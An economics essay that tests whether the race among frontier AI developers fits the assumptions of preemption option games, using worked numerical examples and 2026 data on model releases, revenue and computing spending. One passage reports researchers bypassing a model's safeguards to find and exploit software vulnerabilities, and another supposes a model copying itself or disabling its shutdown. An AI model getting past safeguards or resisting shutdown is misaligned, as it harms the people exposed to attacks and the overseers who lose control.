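# Whether competition among frontier AI developers fits the assumptions of preemption option games

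## How a preemption option game works and what it assumes

A preemption option game is a mathematical model of rivals who must each decide when to make an irreversible investment. It combines two older theories. Real options theory explains why an investor facing an uncertain future often benefits from waiting. The theory of timing games explains why rivals who would all prefer to wait may rush instead, because each fears that another will move first. Economists have used these games to study patent races, property development and the adoption of new technology.

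Economists have recently begun to model competition in artificial intelligence. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, treats the race to artificial general intelligence (AI that could perform all human cognitive tasks) as a preemption game, except that a failed deployment harms everyone. Drew Fudenberg, who co-wrote the founding paper on preemption in the 1980s, uses a different model in *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), in which firms keep advancing their technology and choose only when to stop. Economists therefore differ, at least in practice, over which game companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are playing. The preemption model gives definite answers only for players who meet its assumptions, which are easiest to see by starting with a single investor and adding the rival later.

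### The option to wait

A real option is the right, but not the obligation, to make an irreversible investment now or later. The name comes from finance, where a call option gives its holder the right to buy a share at a set price. Similarly, a firm that could build a factory has the right to pay the building cost and receive the factory. Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, gives the example of a factory that costs $800 and makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $100 today. Next year the price will move to $150 or $50, with equal probability, and stay there.

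At an interest rate of 10%, the factory's expected sales are worth $1,100 in today's money, so building at once has a net present value (the worth of the income minus the cost) of $300. Waiting a year and building only if the price has gone up is worth $386. The firm gives up a year of sales but avoids owning a factory if the price doesn't rise. The $86 difference is the option value of waiting, which is what an investor gains by keeping the decision open while uncertainty resolves. It disappears if the firm can undo the investment at no cost, or if it must build today or never.

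McDonald and Siegel (1982), in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, worked out when to invest in a project whose value changes continuously and at random. They found that the investor should wait until the value reaches a threshold, then invest at once. For parameter values that they call surprisingly reasonable, that threshold is twice the project's cost.

An example shows where the factor of two comes from. Suppose a project costs 100 and then brings a lone investor an income of x a year for ever, where x is demand. Demand has no drift, meaning no tendency to rise or fall on average, and a volatility of 20% a year. (Technically, x follows a geometric Brownian motion, the process finance theorists commonly use for share prices.) At an interest rate of 4%, that income is worth x/0.04, or 25x, so a manager who invests whenever net present value is positive will invest as soon as x passes 4.

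To do better than this the manager needs to know what a future payoff is worth now. Suppose a payment of 1 falls due on the day demand first climbs to some level T. With demand at x today, that promise is worth (x/T)^β, where the option exponent β solves

½σ²β(β − 1) = r

with σ for the volatility and r for the interest rate. (Drift would add a term.) Here 0.02 × β(β − 1) = 0.04, so β = 2. A payment due when demand doubles is worth a quarter of its face value.

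A monopolist chooses the T that maximizes (25T − 100) × (x/T)². That is T = 8, where the project is worth 200. In general the project must be worth β/(β − 1) times its cost before the monopolist invests, or twice its cost when β = 2. At x = 4, where investing at once would earn nothing, the right to invest later is worth 25. McDonald and Siegel report the same figure, 25 cents per dollar of cost, for a project with zero net present value, no expected growth and an exponent of 2.

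One can add a rival to this model without game theory by treating its arrival as bad luck. McDonald and Siegel let the project's value drop suddenly to zero, as it might when somebody else launches a better product, and show that a higher chance of such a drop has exactly the same effect as a higher interest rate. In the example, a 4% chance each year of losing the opportunity lowers the monopolist's threshold from 8 to about 6.6. This captures some of the pressure to hurry, but it leaves out the rival's own reasoning, since the rival is also deciding when to invest and is also worried about coming second. *Strategic investment under uncertainty*, a survey of the field by Chevalier-Roignant, Flath and colleagues (2010), gives this omission as the reason for moving to a game.

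### Leader and follower

The game-theoretic argument predates its use with real options. Fudenberg and Tirole (1985), in *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology*, modeled two firms that can each adopt a new technology, with no uncertainty. Steg (2015), in *Preemptive Investment under Uncertainty*, explains that firms had a reason to wait because the cost of adoption fell over time, but also a reason to hurry because a firm could earn a profit while it was the only adopter. Later authors replaced the falling cost with uncertain demand and kept the rest of the reasoning. Steg objects that they often did this too casually, since arguments about time do not automatically apply to a quantity that can fall as well as rise. For a market that starts small, though, the usual account still holds under the more careful treatment.

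Suppose two identical investors each hold the right to undertake the project. The first to invest, the leader, earns x a year while alone. The follower invests later or never. Once both have invested, each earns 0.5x a year. Solving the game starts with the follower's decision and works back to the leader's.

The follower has no one left to fear. The leader has already moved, so the follower faces the monopolist's problem with half the income. Its project is worth 12.5x, it waits until that is twice the cost, and so it invests at x = 16. Before then its position is worth

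F(x) = 100 × (x/16)²

which is the net gain of 100 that it will make at 16, discounted back to today.

The leader pays 100, collects the whole of x, and loses half of it on the day the follower arrives. At x = 16 the whole income is worth 400 and half of it 200, so the leader's position at the moment of investing is worth

L(x) = 25x − 100 − 200 × (x/16)²

The two formulas, set beside the monopolist's position and the payoff if both should invest at the same moment, give the following values.

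| Demand x | Protected monopolist | Leader | Follower | Each, if both invest at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 25 | −12.5 | 6.3 | −50 |
| 5.33 | 44.4 | 11.1 | 11.1 | −33.3 |
| 8 | 100 | 50 | 25 | 0 |
| 12 | 200 | 87.5 | 56.3 | 50 |
| 16 | 300 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Suppose one investor plans to wait until demand reaches 8, as a monopolist would. The other can see that leading at 8 is worth 50 and following only 25, so it does better to invest just before, at 7.9. But then the first investor does better to invest at 7.8. At x = 6 leading is still worth 21.9 against 14.1 for following, so the undercutting continues. It stops at the preemption threshold, x = 5.33, which is the lowest level of demand at which L(x) = F(x). Below that point an investor would rather let its rival go first. In a race, then, one player invests at 5.33 and the other at 16. Fudenberg and Tirole named this outcome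 rent equalization. The leader has to invest so early to secure its period of monopoly that it ends up no better off than the follower.

The second row of the table shows the cost of this. At 5.33, a monopolist's option is worth 44.4, while each racer's position is worth 11.1, or 22.2 for the two together. Half of the 22.2 difference comes from investing too early, since a monopolist who invested at 5.33 would have a project worth 33.3 net, 11.1 less than the option it gave up. The other half comes from duplication. The follower will eventually spend 100 to take half of an income that the leader was already earning in full, and that future spending has a present value of 11.1. This duplication would happen even if the leader had waited until 8.

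Preemption reduces the option value of waiting but does not eliminate it. The racers in the example still wait beyond x = 4, and they still respond to uncertainty. If volatility doubles to 40%, the monopolist's threshold rises from 8 to 14.9 and the racers' from 5.33 to about 9.1. In other settings, competition reduces the value of waiting further. *Option Exercise Games* (Grenadier, 2002) finds that when firms compete through the quantities they produce, competition brings investment very close to the point of zero net present value. *Effects of Strategic Interactions on the Option Value of Waiting* (Huisman and Kort, 1999) shows that it may even be optimal to invest when the net present value is negative. That can make sense for a firm that already earns something in the market, because if it does not lead, a rival's new product will reduce those earnings.

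The two investors could gain from a bargain. If they agreed at 5.33 that one of them would lead and could safely wait for 8, the leader's position would be worth 22.2 and the follower's still 11.1, leaving a surplus to divide. Huisman, Kort and colleagues (2004), in *Strategic Investment under Uncertainty*, doubt that such a deal would hold, because nobody accepts the follower's role without compensation and a leader who has already invested has no reason to pay it. (If the leader paid in advance, the follower could take the money and invest anyway.) They add that the deal would be illegal.

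### Late starts, weak rivals and joint delay

The race ends at 5.33 only if demand starts below that level and rises to it. A market may also appear suddenly, with demand already well past the threshold. Suppose demand starts at 8. Leading is then worth 50 and following 25, but if both firms invest at once, each gets nothing. Neither both investing nor both waiting is an equilibrium, because either firm would do better by switching. Huisman and colleagues let each firm invest with some probability, and repeat the round immediately if neither does. The probability that leaves each firm indifferent is (L − F)/(L − M), where M is the payoff from investing together. Here it is one half. Each firm then has a one in three chance of leading alone, and there is a one in three chance that both invest by mistake. On average each gets 25, the follower's value, so competition again eliminates the extra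 gain from leading. In Huisman and colleagues' own numerical example, the chance of a mistake is 28%. Some earlier writers ruled out such mistakes by assuming that a coin toss decides who goes first.

The rivals must also be fairly well matched. Huisman and colleagues show that when one firm faces a higher cost, the stronger firm only needs to invest just before the weaker one would want to lead. If the weaker investor in the example must pay 120 instead of 100, the leader can wait until x = 6.9. If it must pay more than about 131, the leader waits until x = 8, as it would without a rival. Rent equalization then no longer holds, and the leader is better off.

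More rivals do not necessarily mean an earlier first investment. Chevalier-Roignant and colleagues describe work by Bouis and others in which the first of three firms invests later than the first of two, though still before a monopolist. The same happens in the example. If three investors end up with a third of x each, they invest at 6, 12 and 24. The second invests at 12 instead of 16 because it is racing against the third. This shortens the first investor's monopoly, so there is less reason to race for it. Fudenberg and Tirole had already warned that rent equalization does not extend to oligopoly in general, and Argenziano and Schmidt-Dengler (2014), in *Clustering in N-Player Preemption Games*, found that with more than two players, some investments may fall on the same date.

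Rivals can sometimes both hold off, but not in the example. A plan to invest jointly at 16 is worth exactly as much as following, and leading is worth more everywhere between 5.33 and 16, so one of them will invest early. Fudenberg and Tirole showed that late joint adoption can be an equilibrium if there is little to gain by preempting. Huisman and colleagues find such cases among firms that already earn money in the market, where each has an income to protect as long as neither invests. In one numerical case, the two wait until demand reaches 24.6, although with no existing business the follower would have invested at 12.3. *Strategic Delay in a Real Options Model of R&D Competition* (Weeds 2000, published as an article in 2002) reaches a similar result for a patent race. Because discovery is random, the first firm to invest gains only a head start, and its rival, which could now lose the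 patent at any time, has less reason to delay its own research. Each firm therefore hesitates to start the race. Joint delay is an equilibrium only if leading is never worth more than continued waiting by both before the joint date. Even then, racing is also an equilibrium, so the delay lasts only while each firm expects the other to hold back.

### The assumptions to test

Azevedo and Paxson (2010), in *Real Options Game Models*, list the features of the standard model in their review of the literature. The cost is sunk, indivisible and fixed, the firms usually number two, each plays once, and the game concerns one project in isolation from everything else the firms do. Some of this is mere convenience. Four assumptions matter most for a comparison with AI developers:

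1. Each player makes one discrete, irreversible investment.
2. The prize goes mostly to whoever invests first.
3. The investor bears the cost of failure.
4. Rivals see each other's moves at once.

In the example, the investment is a single payment of 100 that no one can recover. *Characterizing Coordination in Investment Timing* (Billette de Villemeur, Ruble and Versaevel, 2011) states the usual convention that a firm either has invested or has not, and that the size of the investment is given. Irreversibility makes waiting valuable, because an investor who could recover the 100 at any time would lose nothing by starting at x = 4. It also commits the leader to staying in. The follower stays out until x = 16 because it knows that the leader will not withdraw, and Steg traces Fudenberg and Tirole's whole argument to this power of commitment. Discreteness makes it possible for one firm to invest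 first. If a firm could invest the 100 gradually, learning as it went, there would be no single date on which it became the leader, and its rival could respond to each step with a step of its own.

At x = 5.33, the market's entire future income is worth 133.3. The leader can expect 111.1 of that, or five sixths, because it will be alone in the market for so long before the equal split begins at x = 16. If the leader earned only 0.5x from the start, it would lose this advantage, and both firms would wait for 16. In a winner-take-all market, where the follower gets nothing, the threshold falls to 4. The option to wait is then worthless, and the simple net-present-value rule is correct again, as Weeds points out. Most of the literature falls between these extremes. According to Azevedo and Paxson, the standard model gives the first mover a partial advantage, and complete preemption is the exception.

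The standard papers seldom state their assumption that the leader's failure does not harm the follower, so it is easy to overlook. A leader who invests at 5.33 may find that the market never takes off. With no drift in demand, x has only a one in three chance of ever reaching 16 from there. If it never does, the follower keeps its 100, while the leader has sunk the same sum in a disappointing business. The follower's 11.1 comes from being able to watch the leader take the risk first. Tan observes that the traditional models cap the leader's loss at its sunk cost, and in the example the follower bears none of that loss. If failure meant a catastrophe that also harmed the follower, staying out would no longer protect it.

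The sequence of moves depends on each investor seeing what the other does. Both are ready to invest at x = 5.33. When one does, the other sees it, drops its plan and waits until x reaches 16. If the second investor failed to notice, it would also invest at 5.33, and each would have paid 100 for a half share worth 66.7. In Steg's formal version, each firm's plan applies only until someone invests, and the other firm works out its best reply at that instant. Weeds also assumes that every cost, probability and action is common knowledge, so each firm can calculate the level of x at which its rival will invest. Firms that have to guess each other's costs may end up with a different threshold.

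## One irreversible investment or a sequence of models

A frontier AI developer (a company that builds the most capable models) makes a series of decisions rather than a single one like the investor's payment of 100. It pays for data centers or rents space in them, trains a model there, uses the model internally, and then releases it to customers. Any of these steps could be "the investment" in a preemption game, but they differ greatly in size, in how finely the developer can divide them, and in how much it can undo.

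### Building, training, using and releasing

Data centers cost the most. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent a record $410 billion on capital investment in 2025 (Tom's Hardware, *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion*, 2026). For 2026, *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts the same four companies' spending at $720–740 billion. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) adds SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, for a total of up to $828 billion. In the third quarter, all five companies except Microsoft spent more on capital investment than their operations brought in.

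But companies don't commit these sums all at once. In January the four largest spenders expected to invest about $640 billion during the year. By July they expected to invest at least $720 billion, and in October Microsoft cut its own forecast by $5 billion because outside suppliers delivered capacity late. A company can raise or lower its planned spending every few months as it learns about demand and its rivals.

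Undoing the investment is harder. Google expects its servers and networking equipment to last six years and its data centers seven to 40. Fitzgerald also reports that the company has $924 billion of future purchase commitments, more than four times its capital budget for 2026. But a data center does not lose its value just because its owner's models disappoint. Most of Amazon's spending goes to its cloud business, which rents computing power to other companies, and Anthropic and OpenAI rent much of the computing power they use. A company that lost the race in AI models could still rent its data centers to the winner. It would be in real trouble if demand for AI fell everywhere, because every owner would have spare capacity to sell at once.

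Training a model uses some of that capacity for weeks or months. The developer cannot recover the computing time, but it can save copies of the model along the way, stop if the results are poor, and build the next model on the last. Developers now train models so often that no single model looks like the investment on which everything depends. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Opus 4.1 in August, Opus 4.5 in November and Opus 4.6 in February 2026, about one every three months. By mid-June, roughly four months later, it had added Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and a more capable model, Fable 5. OpenAI went from GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-5.6 by the start of July 2026.

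Internal use is even easier to divide. A developer can give a new model to ten employees or to all of them, restrict it to certain tasks, and switch it off. Afterwards, the developer still has the model's output, such as code and research results, which may contain unnoticed mistakes. A sufficiently dangerous model could also cause harm at this stage, before any customer has used it.

### Withdrawing a release

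A release can be reversed, even though it looks like the natural equivalent of investing first because it is public and starts the competition for customers. On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes Fable 5 as the version for general use, with strong safeguards, and Mythos 5 as a version with fewer safeguards for a small number of partners working on defensive cybersecurity. Three days later, the US government barred all foreign nationals from using either version, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it cut off access for everyone.

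Fable 5, which had been available to hundreds of millions of people, was withdrawn less than five hours after the order arrived. The order came at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Willison (2026), who was sending the model a greeting every minute to see when it would stop answering, lost access at 9:59 p.m.

The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to find software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code exploiting one. Anthropic replied that several weaker models could do the same, but still trained a new filter that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases, though it also refuses harmless requests more often. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. In *Anthropic’s AI models are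 back online after a two-week government standoff*, Bove (2026) calls this a fragile truce.

The reversal therefore left Anthropic with 19 days of lost business and a stricter filter, while its customers could fall back on Opus 4.8. A developer can also release a model gradually, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government asked OpenAI to do the same by limiting GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. This weakens the case for waiting, even for a developer without rivals, because a company that can withdraw a product within hours gives up little by trying it out.

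Anthropic could withdraw its models because they ran only on computers that it or its partners controlled. Customers never held the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A developer that publishes its weights gives up the power to withdraw them. Kimi K2.7, one of the models that reproduced the disputed exploit in Anthropic's tests, comes from Moonshot AI, a Chinese company that has published the weights of earlier models in the series. A government can forbid people to use published or stolen weights, but it cannot delete every copy. A developer would also lose the ability to switch off a model that copied itself elsewhere or disabled the means of shutting it down.

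Publishing weights is a decision made on a particular date, like the investment in an option game. But theft and loss of control are risks from the moment a capable model exists, whether or not the developer releases it. If theft and loss of control are the irreversible events that matter, the analysis should not focus on the release date.

### Races with several stages

Being first matters less if there are later stages in which a rival can overtake. Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues (1983), in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, started with a single-stage race, where a firm's chance of making the discovery grows with the time it has spent on research. The patent is valuable enough to make the race profitable for one firm, but not for two that both stay in until the end. Even a one-day head start then decides the race. The firm that began first will be the first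 to reach the point where continuing is profitable even against a rival, and from then on it will not quit. The other firm would then have to quit, and because both can foresee this, it drops out immediately.

The result changes if the firms must make a preliminary invention before they can work on the final one. Suppose the patent is worth 100, the interest rate is 5%, and a firm working on either stage succeeds at a rate of 20% a year. The first stage costs 6 a year and the second 10. By the paper's formula, the position of a firm alone in the second stage is worth (0.2 × 100 − 10)/(0.05 + 0.2), or 40. If its rival caught up, each firm's position would be worth 22.2. A 20% chance each year of gaining 22.2 does not justify spending 6, so a rival still in the first stage gives up.

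Before either firm has made the preliminary invention, though, both compete. Each is equally likely to make it first and drive the other out, so each position is worth 4.4. If both instead stayed until one won the patent, each would lose 0.6 on average. Starting a year earlier doesn't guarantee a firm the lead here, because a lucky rival can suddenly leapfrog it.

Economists have also studied how much effort firms make during a race. Harris and Vickers (1985), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race*, found that the eventual winner often behaves exactly as if it had no rival, and that competition affects it only in the first stage, if at all. In *Racing with Uncertainty* (1987), they added technological uncertainty and found that the leader makes more effort than the follower and that effort increases as the gap narrows. Grossman and Shapiro (1987), in *Dynamic R&D Competition*, report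 the same pattern in a two-stage race.

This differs from the game in which one investor moves at 5.33 and the other waits for 16. With several stages and well-matched rivals, the first success does not end the contest, and both firms work harder when the one behind catches up. This describes companies that replace their best models every few months better than the single-investment game does. It also implies that competitive pressure would ease if one company pulled far ahead, which a count of releases would not reveal.

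### Adding capacity a little at a time

A data center can earn money as soon as it opens, whereas nobody in a patent race earns anything until the end. Grenadier's model is closer to the data center case, because firms add capacity repeatedly and the price of their output falls as total capacity grows. Back and Paulsen (2009), in *Open-Loop Equilibria and Perfect Competition in Option Exercise Games*, objected that each firm in this model sticks to its plan whatever the others build. If firms could react, any one of them would gain by building sooner and taking the growth that the others were counting on. Back and Paulsen found another equilibrium that survives this objection, in which the option to delay is worth nothing.

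Firms still wait beyond the point where building would be profitable at today's prices. Steg (2024), in *Strategic Irreversible Investment*, derives the price at which they build. With the example's interest rate and volatility, and a cost of 100 per unit of capacity, the two firms build whenever a unit's yearly income reaches 8, the same level at which the monopolist invested. The monopolist's project was then worth 200, but a unit of capacity is worth only 100, because further building will keep its income from ever rising above 8. The firms therefore earn nothing beyond their costs despite waiting, which Steg calls a preemption trap.

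They can escape it, at least partly, by responding to each other. If each firm builds more when the other does, neither gains much from an extra data center, because the rival will add one too. Steg shows that some of the option value can survive this way. Boyer, Lasserre and Moreaux (2010), in *A Dynamic Duopoly Investment Game under Uncertain Market Growth*, assume that capacity comes in large lumps and find that the same two firms may go through periods of preemption and periods of tacit collusion. AI companies that spread their spending over many quarters may therefore still be preempting each other. Divisible investment can make preemption worse or milder than in the standard game, depending on how the companies respond to one another.

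### Learning by investing

An investor waiting for demand to rise can observe it without investing. But a developer usually has to train a larger model to learn what it can do, so waiting usually doesn't provide that information.

Suppose a project costs 100 and has a 30% chance of returning 300. Paying the whole cost at once loses 10 on average, since 0.3 × 300 is 90. Now suppose the developer can first pay 20 to find out whether the project will succeed, and pay the remaining 80 only if it will. The project is then worth 0.3 × (300 − 80) − 20 = 46 on average. The difference of 56 comes from saving 80 in the 70% of cases where the project would have failed (0.7 × 80 = 56).

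The trial can be worth running even if it uses most of the 100. If the developer must spend an amount f of the 100 before it learns the outcome, the project is worth 60 − 0.7f, which is positive as long as f is below about 86. A project that nobody should commit to all at once can therefore be well worth starting now, even without a rival. An outsider who sees companies investing heavily in AI before they know whether it will be profitable might suspect preemption when the companies are only paying for information.

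Developers also learn from releases. Anthropic says testers spent thousands of hours on Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, yet the company still improved them within weeks of the release. Finding this out did relatively little harm because the weakness was minor and Anthropic could withdraw the model.

Staging loses this advantage if the trial itself can cause a catastrophe. Suppose the first stage, which costs 20, carries a 5% chance of a disaster that costs the developer 1,000 and ends the project. The expected gain from the later stage falls to 0.95 × 66 = 62.7, and the expected loss from the disaster is 0.05 × 1,000 = 50. The project is now worth 62.7 − 20 − 50 = −7.3. The right to stop after the first stage saves the 80 that the developer has not yet spent, but it does not prevent a loss during that stage.

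Waiting then becomes valuable again. If a year of safety research would reduce the chance of disaster from 5% to 1%, the project would be worth 35.3 next year, or about 34 today. The developer should wait, even though it would learn nothing about the project's profits.

Taking smaller steps does not necessarily help either. Ten stages with a 2% risk each have a combined risk of about 18%. Small steps are safer if they bring warnings, such as a failure that does limited harm and shows what could go wrong on a larger scale. They are much less useful if the danger is a threshold that nobody can foresee, as *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) in effect assumes. If the threshold is equally likely to lie in the next stage however far a developer has gone, ten safe stages are no evidence that the eleventh will be safe. Pausing may not be enough either. In that paper, developers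 can pause and resume at will, but models that have advanced ahead of safety work remain dangerous during the pause.

### Whether one step decides the race

The best case for keeping the standard model is that all these data centers and releases are preparation for one step that matters far more than the rest, usually taken to be the automation of AI research. Once AI systems can do the work of a developer's researchers, they can help build better AI systems, which can in turn do that work better. The first developer to get there might soon be too far ahead to leapfrog, and in the patent race a tiny lead decided the outcome because leapfrogging was impossible. The step could also be irreversible in the worst sense, if the systems improved themselves beyond anyone's control. Tan's model fits this case because it has a single deployment of artificial general intelligence.

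There are three difficulties. First, research consists of many tasks, and AI systems can take them over one at a time, so there may be no day on which research becomes automated. Second, experiments require computers, which may limit progress even after AI systems can do the thinking. Third, players in a preemption game must be able to recognize the moment to move. The investors in the example both know when demand has reached 5.33, but developers might discover only afterward that they had crossed a threshold, and they can't race to invest at a point they can't identify. A decision to let AI systems run the research without human approval would be easier to recognize, though a developer could take that step gradually too.

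Even if automating research greatly accelerated progress, it might not settle the race. Suppose one developer is six months ahead when it automates its research, and its progress becomes ten times faster. By the time the other developer automates too, the leader has made five years' worth of progress at the old pace. From then on both move at the new speed, so the follower still reaches each milestone six months after the leader, although the gap in capability is ten times larger. Automation would be decisive if the leader could use those six months to do something the follower could not later undo, such as locking up the market or preventing its rival from continuing. Otherwise automation would be a very large step, but the race would continue.

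## How much the first developer wins

If automated research let one developer secure the whole market, its rivals would get nothing. Tan's model assumes that the follower gets nothing. The standard preemption game allows any split of the income, and the players' behavior depends heavily on the split they expect.

### The follower's share

In the example, a lone investor earned x a year and two investors earned 0.5x each. Suppose instead that each earns s times x once both have invested. The follower's project is then worth 25sx, so the follower waits until demand reaches 8/s. Setting the leader's value equal to the follower's, as before, gives a preemption threshold of 8/(2 − s).

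| Each investor's income once both have invested | Follower invests at | Racing leader invests at | Value of each racer's position at that point | Value of a protected monopolist's option at that point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | never | 4 | 0 | 25 |
| 0.5x | 16 | 5.33 | 11.1 | 44.4 |
| 0.8x | 10 | 6.67 | 44.4 | 69.4 |
| 1x | 8 | 8 | 100 | 100 |

Two investors can each earn 0.8 times what a monopolist would if the second brings in customers whom the first did not serve, so that the whole market grows to 1.6 times the monopolist's. When this multiple, s, is 1 for each investor, neither takes anything from the other, and each behaves like a monopolist. The race destroys the whole value of waiting only when the follower gets nothing. Otherwise each racer keeps a fraction s² of the value of the monopolist's option, which is 25% when s is 0.5 and 64% when s is 0.8.

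The leader may also keep a larger share permanently. If it gets 0.7x and the follower gets 0.3x, the racers invest at 4.3 and keep only 9% of the option. So a race can be nearly as intense as in a winner-take-all market even though the follower ends up with a substantial business.

The leader's share also depends on how long it is alone in the market. At 4% interest, the first year of a constant, permanent income makes up only about 4% of its present value. A leader that had such a market to itself for one year and then split it equally would receive 52% of the total value, far less than the five sixths it could expect in the example. A short lead is worth little unless most of the profit comes early or the lead helps the developer stay ahead.

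### Revenue and customers

OpenAI created the mass market for chatbots with ChatGPT in 2022. Anthropic entered later and has since overtaken it in run rate (recent revenue extrapolated to a full year). You and Bye (*An update on AI’s most important number*, 2026) put Anthropic's run rate at $1 billion at the start of 2025, $9 billion at the end of that year and a reported $65 billion by the end of July 2026. EconoTimes put it at about $81 billion by the end of October (*Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026*, 2026) and OpenAI's at about $50 billion at the end of November (*OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November*, 2026).

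These figures exaggerate the gap. When a customer buys through a cloud provider, Anthropic counts the whole payment as revenue, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some of these sales. By Anthropic's method, OpenAI's run rate would be about $70 billion (Mills 2026, *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*). Anthropic, the later entrant, would then have about 54% of the two companies' combined revenue.

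OpenAI kept growing as Anthropic rose, and its run rate tripled in the year to August 2026. The two companies' combined run rate grew from $30 billion to $105 billion in less than eight months. In the table's terms, this suggests that s is between 0.5 and 1, since the second supplier has sold a great deal while the first kept growing. But nobody knows what OpenAI would have earned without Anthropic. OpenAI's revenue was also flat from the end of September to the end of November, so competition may now be costing it more.

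Revenue is an imperfect measure of the prize because the winner wants profit. Anthropic made its first quarterly operating profit in the second quarter of 2026, earning $974 million on revenue of $11.6 billion, according to Huxiu's *Anthropic递交338页S-1招股书 拟纳斯达克上市冲刺美国AI第一股* (2026). The comparison also leaves out Google, which earns money from AI throughout its existing business.

Leads in quality have been short, and customers have responded to them. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the company's stock-market prospectus, Mowshowitz (2026) calls Anthropic's 45% growth in the third quarter a slowdown. Mowshowitz attributes this partly to a period of weaker model quality, when people disliked several versions of Opus and OpenAI's Astra was impressive. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that OpenAI's enterprise sales more than doubled over roughly the same period. By mid-November,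 each company had one of the top two models on Epoch AI's capabilities index, according to the research group's *Our latest work*.

Many of Anthropic's contracts let the customer cut back or leave with little or no notice. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports that about 80% of the company's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay according to use. In June it had about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come, less than its second-quarter revenue. McEachran (2026), in *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus about vendor dependency*, points out that nearly half of Anthropic's sales go through cloud providers. One of those providers is Google, a direct competitor.

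So far, though, customers have mostly stayed. Huxiu gives Anthropic's net revenue retention as about 900%, meaning that existing customers spend about nine times as much as they did a year earlier. That would be hard to achieve if many were leaving. But it does not show that they are locked in, because they could also be spending more with OpenAI.

### Falling prices and fast followers

A developer that reaches a new level of capability first can't charge a high price for long. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks and found that it falls 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents per question with OpenAI's o3 model. Less than 18 months later, the same score cost 0.04 cents per question with GPT-5.6 Luna.

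The cost of a given capability falls fastest at the beginning, by 66% a quarter, and about half as fast two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that developers may be able to charge a premium briefly, until competition and better technology remove it. If revenue from a given capability also fell by 66% every quarter, two thirds of its total revenue would arrive in the first three months. That overstates the effect, since people buy more as the price falls. Even so, developers could have good reason to rush each model out even if nobody wins the market for good, because each new model brings a small gain that goes mostly to whoever releases first.

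Prices have fallen more slowly by other measures. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, collected posted prices for 3,208 models and found that the price of the same model fell by only about 10% a year. Adjusted for quality, prices fell by about half each year. The price per completed task stopped falling because reasoning models use more tokens (the units of text that developers bill for) per task. These results can differ because many buyers do not use the cheapest model that meets their needs. A developer whose customers want the best model may therefore keep much more of its income than the 13-fold figure suggests.

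Rivals also catch up through open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the best open models that fit on a consumer graphics card are a year or less behind the frontier, and concludes that a fixed level of capability would not protect a company's market position for long. Späth (2026), in *The Great AI Game*, writes that open models close the gap within months. Späth adds that this depends on a continuing struggle between companies that protect their best models and others that try to reproduce them more cheaply.

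Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, thinks open models are less of a threat than they appear, because frontier developers also keep making each level of performance cheaper. By the time an open model matches last year's best, it may have to compete with a new commercial model that does the same work for a thirteenth of the old price. Fast imitation therefore limits what a developer can earn if it stops improving its models, but does much less to prevent one that keeps improving them from staying ahead.

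### What could still concentrate the prize

*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) collects several reasons why an early lead might last. One is that users' prompts and corrections help a developer improve its model, which attracts more users and produces more data. Unusual requests may be especially valuable because a developer cannot easily anticipate them. The paper also cites Hagiu and Wright, who argue that this effect is weaker when rivals can obtain similar data or when a model soon stops learning much from more of it. Anthropic overtook OpenAI in revenue despite OpenAI's early lead in users.

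AI that speeds up AI research could have a larger effect. Choi and colleagues cite Korinek and Vipra, who think it could put the leading developer far enough ahead to dominate the market. Stewart (2026) reports in *The Epoch Brief* that OpenAI's internal spending on AI coding is already rising sharply. The leader's advantage is smaller if it sells everyone the models it uses itself, because competitors can then use them for their own research. Keeping its best models to itself would increase the advantage, but the leader would give up sales in the meantime.

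Switching costs take longer to give the first developer an advantage. An AI agent that has learned a company's habits and connects to its other software is harder to replace than a chatbot. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), a note for investors, makes this case for the coding tool Claude Code and argues that switching costs will outlast leads on benchmarks. Anthropic's pricing, however, suggests that its customers could still leave. Kahn reports that it offers them discounts for signing multi-year contracts they cannot cancel, which it would not need to do if they had no realistic alternative.

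Computing power is the most tangible barrier to entry. As training becomes more expensive, a market of a given size can support fewer developers. Anthropic spent $433 million on computing and infrastructure in 2023, and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic's purchase and lease commitments, almost all for computing, had reached $900.9 billion by November. It would be very difficult for a new company to raise such sums.

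Chinese developers also cannot freely buy the best American chips. Epoch AI estimates that a large Huawei data center in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, which belongs to SpaceX. Smuggling narrows the gap a little, and Stewart cites trade data suggesting that $3 billion of chips reached China through Malaysia.

The scarcity of computing power suggests a market with a few large developers rather than one. Several American companies can afford it, and its owners are willing to sell to competitors. Anthropic's suppliers include Google, Microsoft and SpaceX, which all have their own models.

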